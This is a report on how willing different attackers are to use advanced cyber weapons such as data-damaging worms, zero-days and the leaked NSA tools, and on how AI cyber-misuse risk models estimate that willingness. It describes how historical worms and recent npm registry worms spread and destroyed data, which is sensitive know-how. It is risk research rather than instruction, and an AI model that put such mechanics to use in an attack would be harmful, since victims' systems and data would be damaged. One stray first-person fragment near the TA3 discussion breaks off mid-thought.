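# How willing attackers are to use advanced cyber weapons, and how AI misuse risk models account for it

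## What willingness means and which attackers are in question

A cyber weapon is software that lets its user break into, disrupt or damage someone else's computers. The most powerful ones take rare skill to build, so mostly states have had them. AI may change that, because current systems can find security flaws in real software. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that AI models became dramatically better at writing code to attack such flaws in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

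The harm from AI misuse in cyberattacks would depend on attackers' intentions as well as the model's capabilities. A developer can test whether a model writes a working exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to take control of a system or disrupt it, but no similar test exists for the intentions of people who might want one. So anyone who models the risk also has to estimate who would use a powerful exploit if it became easy to obtain, and for what.

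### The weapons

An exploit starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate jobs that require different skills. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch (an update that fixes the flaw) exists for it. The maker usually issues a patch some time after learning of the flaw, and users take more time to install it, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers well after it stops being secret.

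A worm is malicious software that spreads from system to system by itself. Many early worms travelled by email and needed people to open an attachment, while others need no action from the victim. Some worms only clog networks with traffic or recruit machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that the attacker controls. Halstead and Righetti study the data-damaging worm, which wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on a large number of systems. WannaCry and NotPetya, two data-damaging worms from 2017, were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

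They use the term "elite exploit" for the tool that would put such a worm within reach of many more people. An elite exploit must work without any action by the victim, run the attacker's code remotely with an administrator's privileges or higher, and be effective against more than 10 million systems. It doesn't have to be a zero-day or be used in a worm. A state could use the same code to spy quietly on a handful of targets, which is one reason why we can infer little about what someone will do with an elite exploit from the fact that they have one.

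### Willing, able, and actually trying

Willingness is the probability that an actor would launch a given kind of attack within a stated period if it were able to. Capability is the probability that the actor could carry out the attack if it wanted to. A teenager who would release a worm tomorrow but has no idea how to make one has high willingness and almost no capability. GovAI's model uses one-year values for both and multiplies them to get the probability of an attack.

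Willingness depends on both the actor and the attack. A ransomware gang (criminals who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment) may be nearly certain to extort some company this year but have no interest in wrecking a million computers.

Opportunity is a separate factor, which covers whether the target has a flaw to attack and whether the attacker can get the tool. Analysts often combine it with the other factors. RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies can protect their models from theft, drew on experts to score the feasibility of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5. Each score covers whether the flaw exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and the risk. A combined score suits a company deciding what to defend against, but a modeller who mistook it for a measure of capability and multiplied it by willingness would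 count willingness twice.

The attempt rate is the number of attacks that an actor, or a class of actors, tries per year. It has no upper limit. Willingness is a probability and cannot exceed 100%, so a group that attacks once a year and one that attacks every week can both have a willingness near 100%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by SaferAI, builds nine risk models from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack.

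Those models have no separate term for willingness. Murray and colleagues infer intent from the type of actor and the type of attack, and any reluctance has to show up as fewer actors or fewer attempts. They also treat an attacker who fails completely at the preparations as one who makes fewer attempts, so the number of attempts reflects some inability as well as reluctance. They assume the attacker has access to AI. Handling willingness this way seems reasonable for ransomware, since the motive is hardly in doubt and there are past attacks to count. An attack that almost nobody has ever been able to make has no known attempt rate, so a modeller has to estimate willingness directly.

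### Why a quiet record is hard to read

That estimate is difficult because willingness can be observed only in actors who already have the capability. A group that has never launched a worm may have chosen not to or may have been unable to. This problem affects nearly all the evidence on the subject.

A long period without attacks is strong evidence of low willingness only if the actors were capable of attacking. Suppose that a class of actors launches no worm for 20 years, and treat the years as independent. If the class was fully capable throughout, a yearly willingness of 20% would give only about a 1% chance of seeing no worm, so the true figure is probably lower. If the class instead had only a 1% chance of being capable in any given year, the chance of seeing no worm would be 96% at 20% willingness and still 82% at 100% willingness, so the absence of worms would be almost no evidence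 of how willing the class was.

Halstead and Righetti know of no state that has released a data-damaging worm since Russia launched NotPetya. They suggest that states may fear the backlash when a worm hits countries outside the conflict, and add in a note that a lack of technical capacity or a preference for keeping elite exploits for espionage would also explain the absence of such worms. If AI makes exploits easier to develop, the effect depends on which explanation is right. It would change little if states fear the backlash, but could change a great deal if they lack the means. If they are saving scarce exploits for espionage, a larger supply would remove the reason to save them and make states more willing to release worms. It is therefore a mistake to treat willingness as fixed while AI raises capability.

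There may also be few known attacks because the public record is incomplete. RAND warns that only some attacks become public, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never had. This greatly affects counts of espionage, but it should have less effect on counts of worms that destroy data on hundreds of thousands of machines, because the victims notice, even if nobody can establish who was responsible.

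The evidence on willingness also has a selection problem, because the actors who can build the strongest exploits today are mostly states, which have territory, allies and trade to lose. AI would give individuals the means to build them too, and the past behavior of governments is a poor guide to what those individuals would do.

### Intended, foreseen and accidental harm

Attackers often cause harm they did not set out to cause, which complicates the question of what they are willing to use cyber weapons for. Halstead and Righetti distinguish the aim of an attack from side effects the attacker foresees and from accidental harm, which the attacker neither wants nor expects. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money and could foresee severe economic damage, whereas Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine but also hurt companies in Russia. Halstead and Righetti keep foreseen side effects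 separate from aims for clarity, though some people would call both intended.

These distinctions are harder to apply to worms than to most attacks, because whoever releases a worm chooses where it starts but has little control over where it spreads. Halstead and Righetti think a substantial fraction of NotPetya's economic damage may have been accidental.

To measure willingness, researchers should therefore ask whether an actor would launch the attack, whether or not the actor wants the resulting damage. Presumably more people would release a worm for money, or to prove that they can, than would choose to cause $10 billion in damage, but the damage may be the same. A survey about "destructive intent" will therefore miss some relevant attackers, while one about "launching a worm" will include some people who badly misjudge the harm it would do.

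### Five levels of operation, five classes of attacker

Both GovAI and Murray and colleagues sort attackers using RAND's five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The levels are based on the people, time and money behind an operation, and RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions in full.

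GovAI uses these operation levels to sort threat actors into five classes, TA1 to TA5, based on the most demanding operation each actor can mount. For example, a criminal group that can mount OC3 operations but nothing harder is a TA3 actor.

| Level and class | People | Time | Budget per operation | Typical actors | GovAI's estimate of their number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, TA1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
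| OC2, TA2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3, TA3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4, TA4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Capable states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 |
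| OC5, TA5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

An actor's class reflects the most advanced operations it can carry out, and most of its operations are less advanced than that. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. Halstead and Righetti place the states behind the 2017 worms in TA4 and TA5, but judge that the attacks themselves were not OC4 or OC5 operations. To simplify the analysis, they also assume that all actors in a class are equally capable, so they treat Iran as equal to North Korea and China as equal to the United States.

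The numbers of actors come from GovAI's pilot survey, which had at most 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti call them uncertain. They matter a lot because each of GovAI's willingness figures is the probability that at least one member of a class of actors would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able. If each of N members independently has the same probability w of doing so, the figure for the class is 1 − (1 − w)^N.

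Suppose w is 1 in 100,000 for everybody. In a class of a million, at least one willing attacker is all but certain (99.995%). In a class of 1,000 the probability is about 1%, and in a class of five it is 0.005%. Real attackers do not share one probability or decide independently, since a war or a much-publicised success could move many of them at once. But the arithmetic shows that a very high figure for TA1 need not mean that the typical hobbyist is reckless. Halstead and Righetti concede the point in a note, saying that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been preferable.

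Counting each state as one actor causes a related problem. The table lists China once, although RAND reports that a former FBI director implied the country has more than 175,000 hackers. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that analysts in the field would usually treat separate state teams as separate actors. Treating a state as one actor is a fair approximation when its national leadership deliberately decides whether to attack. It is much less accurate if a unit or contractor might act without clear orders, because each additional team then adds another chance that someone will attack.

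TA3 is the class I would trust least as a guide to motive, if the first person were allowed here;

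## What recorded attacks show: worms and zero-day exploits by type of attacker

Past attacks are the most direct evidence of attackers' willingness, because someone chose to launch each one. Large worms provide little of this evidence. They were common around 2000 but have been rare since, and nobody knows for certain who wrote many of the early ones.

### Seventeen worms

Most analysis of the subject starts from a list by Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who used to run a service that tallies insurers' losses from catastrophes. He searched for public estimates of what cyberattacks since 1998 had cost, and kept those that cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars and hit many companies. He chose $800 million over $1 billion because the lower limit brought in two more events. He didn't define "many" exactly, but told Halstead and Righetti that more than 25 victim companies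 would definitely be enough and more than 10 plausibly would. The list excludes attacks on a single company, such as the $1.4 billion breach at the credit bureau Equifax.

The 2024 version of the list has 21 events. Halstead and Righetti count 17 of them as worms and sort the worms by attacker. Only four of the worms damaged data. Most of the others caused harm by flooding networks with traffic or by using infected machines to knock particular websites offline.

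| Attacker | Worms | Damaged data |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist or individual professional (TA1 or TA2) | Melissa (1999), ILOVEYOU (2000), Sasser (2004) | ILOVEYOU |
| Probably TA1 or TA2 | Klez (2001), SirCam (2001), SoBig (2003), SQL Slammer (2003), MyDoom (2004) | SirCam |
| Unknown | CodeRed (2001), Nimda (2001), Swen (2003), Mimail (2003) | None |
| Organised group (TA3) | Yaha (2003), Storm Worm (2007), Conficker (2008) | None |
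| State (TA4 or TA5) | WannaCry (2017), NotPetya (2017) | Both |

Thirteen of the 17 worms date from 1999 to 2004, two from 2007 and 2008, and the last two, both launched by states, from 2017. The obvious interpretation, which Halstead and Righetti share, is that many low-skilled people launched large worms before 2005 and that such people can no longer do so.

The table is weaker evidence of willingness to destroy data. Five of the worms used an elite exploit by Halstead and Righetti's definition: Nimda, Sasser, Conficker and the two from 2017. The attackers behind the first three had exploits strong enough for a data-damaging worm, but released worms that left data alone. ILOVEYOU and SirCam did damage data, but they spread by email and needed no elite exploit. SirCam is a marginal case, since it tried to delete files only under certain conditions and a bug disabled at least part of its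 payload. Three cases can't settle much, but they do mean that a count of early worms overstates how many people wanted to wipe computers. Halstead and Righetti claim only that a range of actors were willing to cause widespread disruption.

### ILOVEYOU, Sasser and Conficker

The ILOVEYOU worm reached about 50 million systems in 2000. Victims had to open an email attachment, after which the worm corrupted their documents beyond recovery and sent their passwords to its creator. Later variants wiped the whole hard drive. The creator apparently wanted to prove his skill, although the password theft suggests he had other motives too. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that the worm took about two person-weeks to make.

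The Sasser worm of 2004 needed no action from the victim and infected between 500,000 and a million systems. It carried no destructive payload, and the damage came from the traffic it generated, which led many companies to shut down their systems. Authorities suspected that its author, too, wanted to show what he could do. Microsoft had already patched the flaw, and Halstead and Righetti think many more systems would have been vulnerable if the worm had come out first. Sasser is about as close as the record comes to the case that worries people about AI, in which a single person has an elite exploit, and its author released the worm but did not use it to destroy anything.

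A Ukrainian criminal group released the Conficker worm in 2008 and ended up in control of roughly 10 million machines. The group never used them for a significant attack. The worm had spread further than the group intended, security researchers around the world were watching it, and the group feared prosecution. Conficker is unusual evidence because the attackers were able to do enormous harm for a time, yet left the botnet almost idle. They had still been willing to release a worm they could not control.

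### Guessing at motives

Halstead and Righetti also assign motives to the worms. About a quarter (Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker and WannaCry) had a clear financial aim, and SoBig and MyDoom may have had one. Another quarter (Melissa, ILOVEYOU, CodeRed and Sasser) may have been attempts at broad destruction. Yaha and NotPetya had narrow targets. A group of Indian hackers used Yaha to attack Pakistani websites in retaliation against Pakistani hackers. The motive is unknown for five worms, or about 30%. Some worms fall into two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

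Much of this is guesswork. For nine of the 17 worms, Halstead and Righetti cannot confidently classify the author, and only six worms have a motive listed without a question mark. All four possible cases of broad destruction have a question mark. Melissa's author said the damage was accidental, but he would have had reason to say so even if it was deliberate. The list therefore contains no confirmed case of anyone, at any level of skill, releasing a worm to do as much damage as possible.

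Halstead and Righetti reason that whoever wrote the five worms with unknown motives probably wanted destruction or recognition, because there was no obvious way to make money from them. That inference seems too quick. Klez and Swen disabled antivirus software, which leaves a machine open to other malware, and Nimda gave attackers elevated privileges on infected systems. Spammers were already using worms to build their networks by 2003, and they would have wanted such machines. How these five worms are classified makes a real difference to the totals. Halstead and Righetti estimate that individuals released between four and nine destructively motivated worms from 1998 to 2005.

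### Whether the decline is real

A worm enters Johansmeyer's list only if someone published a large enough damage figure for it, and these figures are poor. The updated list in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources, eight of which are popular articles of the "ten worst viruses" kind. Hardly any of the sources explain their methods, and many seem to have copied one another. Johansmeyer acknowledges this and calls his figure for the 1998 Chernobyl virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

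Many of the largest early loss figures come from one security firm, mi2g, whose critics accused it of inflating losses to attract attention and customers. Johansmeyer considers the firm credible, partly because other experts bothered to criticise it, which is an odd argument. Halstead and Righetti side with the critics, pointing out that estimates of SoBig's damage in a single congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Melissa's author admitted in his plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage, while a source behind the dataset put it above $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more.

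They still trust the trend because they found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time, but their own appendix contains one. On mi2g's numbers, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey that the FBI helped to run among American organisations found 1.6-fold growth. If the survey is closer to the truth, the exaggeration was worst in the years when worms appear to have peaked. The list includes only worms with high damage figures, so inflated figures would also have inflated the number of worms.

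A rough check suggests that the decline remains despite this problem, though it is smaller. If every pre-2005 figure in Johansmeyer's 2026 table were ten times too high, seven of the 13 worms from that period would still meet the $800 million threshold (now in 2025 dollars), compared with four in all the years since. If the figures were a hundred times too high, none of the 13 would meet it and the decline would disappear.

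Infection counts are better evidence because they do not depend on cost estimates. Eight of the 17 worms infected at least a million systems, and all eight date from 2008 or earlier. Among later worms, WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems and NotPetya about 670,000. The counts cover only worms on the list, and some come from press reports of the time, but an error large enough to reverse the pattern seems unlikely.

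Johansmeyer's newer table lists 24 events. He dropped Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear facility, and added four events from 2023 and 2024, none of which is a worm. The additions include the extortion attack on Change Healthcare and the CrowdStrike outage.

### Better defences or different motives

The decline may have happened because worms became too hard for most people to make, or because the people who could make them came to want something else. AI that made exploits easy to produce would remove the first cause but not the second.

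Halstead and Righetti favour better defences. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. The early worms depended heavily on unpatched machines. CodeRed attacked a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, SQL Slammer one patched six months earlier, and Klez one patched a year earlier. If 90% of users had been up to date, each worm would have had far fewer machines to infect.

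Email filtering closed the other main route, which most of the early worms had used. Microsoft introduced a filter in 2003 that was stopping more than 90% of spam by the following year, and Google now claims to catch over 99.9%. These are the companies' own figures and they measure spam rather than worms, but a worm that mails itself to millions of people looks a lot like spam.

Halstead and Righetti's third piece of evidence is development effort. In a 2018 study, Calleja and colleagues estimated that the average piece of malware in their sample took about one person-month to write in 2000 and about ten in 2018. Halstead and Righetti themselves estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya needed at least a person-year of state-level skill, compared with two person-months for Sasser. This is weaker evidence than the patching figures because it measures how much work malware writers put in, not the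 minimum needed. Professional criminals might write more elaborate software simply because they have more to gain from it.

There is also some evidence that motives changed. None of the six worms from 1999 to 2001 was likely made for money. Of the nine from 2003 to 2008, three clearly were and two more may have been. After 2004, every non-government worm on the list came from a criminal group seeking money. So attackers began to pursue profit while worms were still common. Conficker's makers learned that a very large worm attracts too much attention to be profitable.

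Better defences explain the hobbyists' disappearance more convincingly than a change in motive does. People did not stop wanting to show off in 2004, and presumably far more people have some hacking skill now than did then. For organised criminals, both explanations probably apply. One way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to find an area of computing where worms became easy again and see which types of attacker used them.

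### The worms in software package registries

Something similar has happened since 2025. Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries. One of the largest is npm, for the JavaScript language. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It stole the credentials developers use to publish packages, then used them to publish infected versions of those developers' other packages. Because it spread using stolen credentials, it didn't need an elite exploit.

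The first wave compromised hundreds of packages, according to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The worm stole passwords and access keys, including keys to cloud services. A second wave in November created more than 25,000 malicious code repositories across about 350 user accounts. This time, if the worm could not steal credentials or find a way to send them out, it tried to overwrite and delete every file in the user's home directory that the user could write to. Datadog Security Labs similarly reports that the worm deleted files only if it could neither spread nor send out data.

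The next big wave came on 11 May 2026. A group called TeamPCP claimed it, and Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) analyses it in detail. The worm again stole credentials. It then kept checking whether a stolen credential still worked, and tried to delete the home directory if the victim had cancelled the credential. Previously, deletion had been a last resort when theft failed. The worm also shut itself down on any computer set to Russian. A day later, the full code appeared in public with advice to future operators.

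More attacks followed quickly. On 19 May, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that in August a variant called ChainDrop put credential-stealing software into more than 1,300 packages. By October, Trent (2026) argued in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks had gone from novel to ordinary within the year.

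It is less clear who was responsible for the whole series. Akamai attributes an eight-month campaign to TeamPCP, which would date back to the first wave. At the time of the second wave, however, the security company Wiz said that this wave "may involve different actors", as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Australian police have since charged two alleged members of TeamPCP over attacks that exposed more than 500,000 credentials, according to Waqas (2026) in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*. Less than two weeks after news of the charges, a known version of the worm turned up in four more npm releases, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. Anyone could have been responsible for those releases, because the worm's code was public.

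The claim that criminal groups avoid destructive worms matters for risk models, and these attacks bear directly on it. Halstead and Righetti know of no organised group that released a worm while intending or foreseeing broad destruction, and no criminal group that designed one to infect and damage as many systems as possible.

The narrower claim about design still holds. The registry worms appear to be built to make money. They search for cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, and a ransomware gang called Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP before the May wave. Wiping a developer's machine earns the attacker nothing directly, but the May version threatens it as punishment for locking the attacker out.

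The broader claim, about foreseeing destruction, now looks doubtful. Unit 42's first advice to victims of the earlier waves was to replace all their credentials immediately. This is the standard response to credential theft, and anyone capable of writing the worm would know it. Whoever then made the worm delete data when a victim cancelled a credential must have expected some victims, perhaps a great many, to trigger the deletion. These criminals were willing to release a worm that would destroy strangers' data in foreseeable circumstances, as long as the destruction helped them to steal.

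Neither Unit 42 nor Akamai says how many machines these worms wiped. The published counts are of packages, repositories and credentials, so they can't be compared with ILOVEYOU's 50 million systems. The worms may not have damaged enough systems to count as data-damaging worms. They are better evidence of the risks criminals will take than of how much harm results.

The exemption for Russian-language computers suggests that the authors worried about consequences from at least one government, but not every wave included it. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, blocked more than 1,700 attacks by the November version, and 18.5% of them were in Russia, more than in any other country. The ranking means little because the company's customers are probably concentrated there, but that version plainly did run on Russian machines.

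Evidence from the registries partly supports both explanations for the earlier decline of worms. Self-spreading attacks returned once attackers found a place with weak defences, which fits the view that defences had been holding them back. But most of these attackers were thieves. Nobody has yet used the registries to spread a worm that, like ILOVEYOU, corrupts files on every machine it reaches, even though code for a registry worm has been public since May 2026 and removing the condition on its deletion routine would presumably be much easier than writing the worm. However, a few months is a short time for drawing conclusions about hobbyists, and registry attacks mainly threaten developers rather than the general public.

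### Who uses zero-days

Attackers rarely use powerful exploits in worms. Google's threat intelligence group publishes the best regular count of more ordinary uses, a yearly review of zero-days exploited in the wild (against real targets). In the review for 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90, up from 78 in 2024 and below the record of 100 in 2023.

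Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker, and 18 of those definitely or probably to spyware vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). These vendors are companies that sell hacking tools for surveillance. Charrier and colleagues attribute nine to criminals, which leaves 15 for state espionage groups. This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to states' own hackers. Vendors sell mainly to governments, so the change may reflect where states get their exploits more than who wants to use them.

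Groups linked to China used at least ten zero-day exploits, twice as many as in 2024 and slightly fewer than the 12 of 2023. They concentrated on network equipment that is hard to monitor and offers long-term access. North Korean groups' use fell from five to none. That drop is weak evidence of a change in behavior, because numbers this small vary a lot from year to year and the groups may have avoided detection.

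The criminals' total nearly matched their 2023 record of ten. In one case, attackers who claimed a link to the CL0P extortion brand exploited flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed, then emailed executives at many organisations to say they had stolen their data. In another, Google for the first time observed a group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp using a zero-day to break into systems. Criminals can evidently get such exploits and are willing to use them. In the cases Charrier and colleagues describe, criminals use zero-days to steal and extort, much as TeamPCP did without them.

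The count is an incomplete guide to willingness because it covers only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and Google has no attribution for 48 of the 90. It probably understates use by states and spyware vendors most, since attackers who hide better are less likely to appear in it. Late discoveries also raise the totals after publication. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) originally put the 2023 total at 97, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) recorded Google's original 2024 total as 75.

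The total also counts flaws rather than attacks or attackers. Attackers may use one flaw in a single intrusion or in a campaign against hundreds of companies, and several of the phone attacks of 2025 each used three or more flaws in sequence, so one operation could add three to the total. Many of the 90 would not qualify as elite exploits. The count excludes flaws that attackers exploit only after a patch is available, so it would have left out those used by CodeRed, SQL Slammer, Klez and Sasser. The figures therefore provide a good deal of evidence about well-funded attackers who value secrecy, but almost none about the hobbyists and lone professionals who released many of the early worms.

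## Who used powerful hacking tools once they leaked

A leak gives strong exploits to people who could never have written them. Many actors become more capable at once, for a reason unrelated to their intentions, so researchers can see which of them attack. Halstead and Righetti describe the best-known leak, of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), as an unusual natural experiment. It is the closest precedent on record for AI suddenly making elite exploits easy to get.

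### The NSA tools and the worms of 2017

The NSA had developed an exploit called EternalBlue by 2012. Its analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code, and the agency then used the exploit for surveillance and counterterrorism for at least five years. EternalBlue gave an attacker full control of Windows computers over a network without any action by the victim. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March. About 400 million systems had been vulnerable before the patch, and many users were slow to install it. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

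WannaCry began spreading 28 days later, on 12 May. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom in bitcoin and infected about 230,000 systems. It stopped encrypting new machines after seven hours because the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had found a kill switch in its code. The United States has indicted three North Koreans for making it. North Korea apparently wanted money, but the worm's bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000. The worm could not match a payment to a particular computer, so paying the ransom did little to help victims.

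NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. Russian hackers had broken into the maker of an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and they spread the worm through that program. The worm could move within an organisation's network but not across the internet to others, which should have kept most of the damage in Ukraine. It spread abroad through multinational companies, such as the shipping firm Maersk, whose Ukrainian computers were connected to the rest of their networks. It also stole passwords, which let it reach patched machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could decrypt the files, so the demand was probably a disguise.

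Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. For NotPetya they rely mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added the losses reported by eight companies ($1.8 billion) to the revenue lost by firms further down their supply chains ($7.3 billion). That total excludes governments and all Ukrainian companies. Including them raises it to roughly $17 billion, while a cruder estimate based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister gives only $2.6 billion. The estimate of about 670,000 infections is even less certain, because Halstead and Righetti extrapolated it to the world from one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine.

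Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so they multiplied its number of infections by NotPetya's cost per infection. The result, about $4 billion, is an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine than NotPetya did.

### Whether North Korea meant to release WannaCry

Hutchins has suggested, based on the number of mistakes in the code, that WannaCry got out by accident before its makers had finished it. The broken payment system fits this theory, because a group that wanted ransom money had good reason to fix it before launch. But a careless team could also have made these mistakes while rushing to use EternalBlue before too many people installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti mention the possibility of an accident without taking a side.

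Even if the release was an accident, North Korea had built ransomware that spread by itself and presumably intended to use it on somebody. But it would not have decided to launch this worm against the whole internet in May 2017. WannaCry would then be strong evidence of what North Korea was preparing, but weaker evidence of what it was willing to do.

Halstead and Righetti treat WannaCry's many errors as a sign that building a worm is hard even for state hackers who already have an elite exploit. But if the worm escaped before it was finished, the errors are much weaker evidence of how skilled the hackers were.

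### A worm that did no damage

Someone else used the leaked tools to build EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two. Some observers thought it was more complex than WannaCry, but it had no destructive payload. Its author shut it down within a few weeks, after the press noticed it. Nobody has established who the author was, how skilled they were or whether they worked alone.

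Halstead and Righetti use EternalRocks as evidence that the exploits were the main thing worm-makers lacked, since another complex worm appeared so soon after the exploits became public. EternalRocks is also evidence about willingness, because its author had already done the difficult work of making the tools spread by themselves, and adding a destructive payload would have been comparatively little work. Halstead and Righetti report that payloads like those in the two state worms now sell for about $1,000. The author evidently did not want to destroy data, or at least had not decided to by the time the press began covering the worm.

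### Why the destructive worms came from states

There are perhaps a million hobbyist hackers, and any of them could have downloaded EternalBlue from 14 April onward. But both destructive worms came from states, which are few and have more to lose.

Halstead and Righetti think that others were willing to use the leaked exploits but ran out of time. They judge that a worm using the exploits would have been effective for only about three months, until most users had installed the patch. They roughly estimate that WannaCry took between three person-months and about two person-years of work, so a hobbyist working alone would have needed at least the whole three months.

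The two states also had a head start of months over hobbyists who began on the day of the leak. Security researchers found an early version of WannaCry, which could not yet spread, on 9 February. The Russian group behind NotPetya started work in December 2016 and may have had the NSA exploits by February, weeks before the public did. Both projects were already under way when the April leak gave them a better way to spread.

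Alternatively, fewer people may have wanted to release a destructive worm than Halstead and Righetti assume. They say that organised criminal groups may have held back because they were not very willing, but they do not apply the same doubt to hobbyists, because it seems so likely that at least one person in a million would do it.

A rough calculation shows that hobbyists could have included some people willing to attack and thousands able to, and still produced no attack. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a randomly chosen hobbyist who already had an elite exploit would have a 0.1% to 2% chance of being able to build the rest of a data-damaging worm within a year. In a population of a million hobbyists, between 1,000 and 20,000 could do it. If one hobbyist in 100,000 is willing, that makes ten people. If skill and willingness are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the ten is also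 able is between 1% and 18%.

If instead one hobbyist in 1,000 were willing, the chance of at least one attacker over a full year would be between 63% and nearly 100%. The absence of a hobbyist worm in 2017 is evidence against willingness that high, but it isn't decisive, because people had much less than a year. If the shorter time cut each person's chance of success to a tenth of the lower estimate, the chance of at least one attacker would fall from 63% to about 10%.

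With help from AI, the ten willing people might not stay harmless. A model that produced only the exploit would put them roughly where they were in April 2017, but one that also helped them finish the worm would turn most of them into attackers. If the true number of willing hobbyists is zero, neither model adds any risk from this group.

### What criminals did with the same exploit

Criminal use of EternalBlue helps distinguish between the two explanations. The security company Proofpoint reported in May 2017 that attackers had been using it since at least 2 May, and possibly since 24 April, to install Adylkuzz, a program that made other people's computers generate cryptocurrency for the attackers. Criminals were therefore using the exploit on a large scale before WannaCry appeared. In January 2018 Proofpoint described another such network, Smominru, which had used EternalBlue to help take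 over more than 526,000 Windows machines, over twice as many as WannaCry infected.

The evidence suggests that these attackers, who were after money, held back more from low willingness to destroy data than from a lack of skill. They could already run software of their choice on hundreds of thousands of machines, and could have encrypted or wiped the data on them. Instead, they used the machines in a way that made money only as long as the owners didn't notice.

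Smominru is also some evidence against the three-month limit. Its operators may have captured many of the machines early, but the network's size nine months after the leak suggests that a great many people had still not installed the patch. If the opportunity lasted that long, a shortage of time is a less likely explanation for the lack of hobbyist worms.

This evidence does not settle what hobbyists wanted. Unfinished destructive worms built on EternalBlue, found on seized computers or in old forum posts, would be good evidence that hobbyists were willing to attack but could not complete the work. If many skilled hobbyists downloaded the tools and only experimented with them, that would suggest they were unwilling. It would also help to know what hobbyists do when someone publishes a weapon that is ready to use.

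### Mirai

At the end of September 2016, an American student named Paras Jha posted the complete code of the Mirai worm on a criminal forum. He had built Mirai with two other young men. It gathered poorly secured routers, cameras and other household devices into a botnet for knocking websites offline.

Other people were using Mirai's code within weeks of its leak. On 21 October a botnet built from it disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. According to the US Justice Department, one of the people responsible was under 18, and the group was trying to take Sony's PlayStation network offline. In November a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers while trying to enlarge his own Mirai botnet. A representative of a Liberian telecoms company had been paying him to attack a competitor.

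Mirai supports Halstead and Righetti's view that the work still needed to complete the leaked tools held people back in 2017. Mirai was a complete tool, and a teenager and a hacker for hire both used it almost at once, causing far more disruption than they needed to. But neither attack destroyed data. The attackers wanted to take a gaming service offline or earn a fee, and the wider damage was a side effect. They were more like the people who wrote the early worms that clogged networks than the makers of NotPetya.

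### Coruna and DarkSword

Two sets of iPhone exploits that changed hands in 2025 and 2026 are a more recent comparison. Both were mostly ready to use, and both could take over a phone when its owner opened a web page. Neither is an elite exploit as Halstead and Righetti define the term, because the owner has to open the page.

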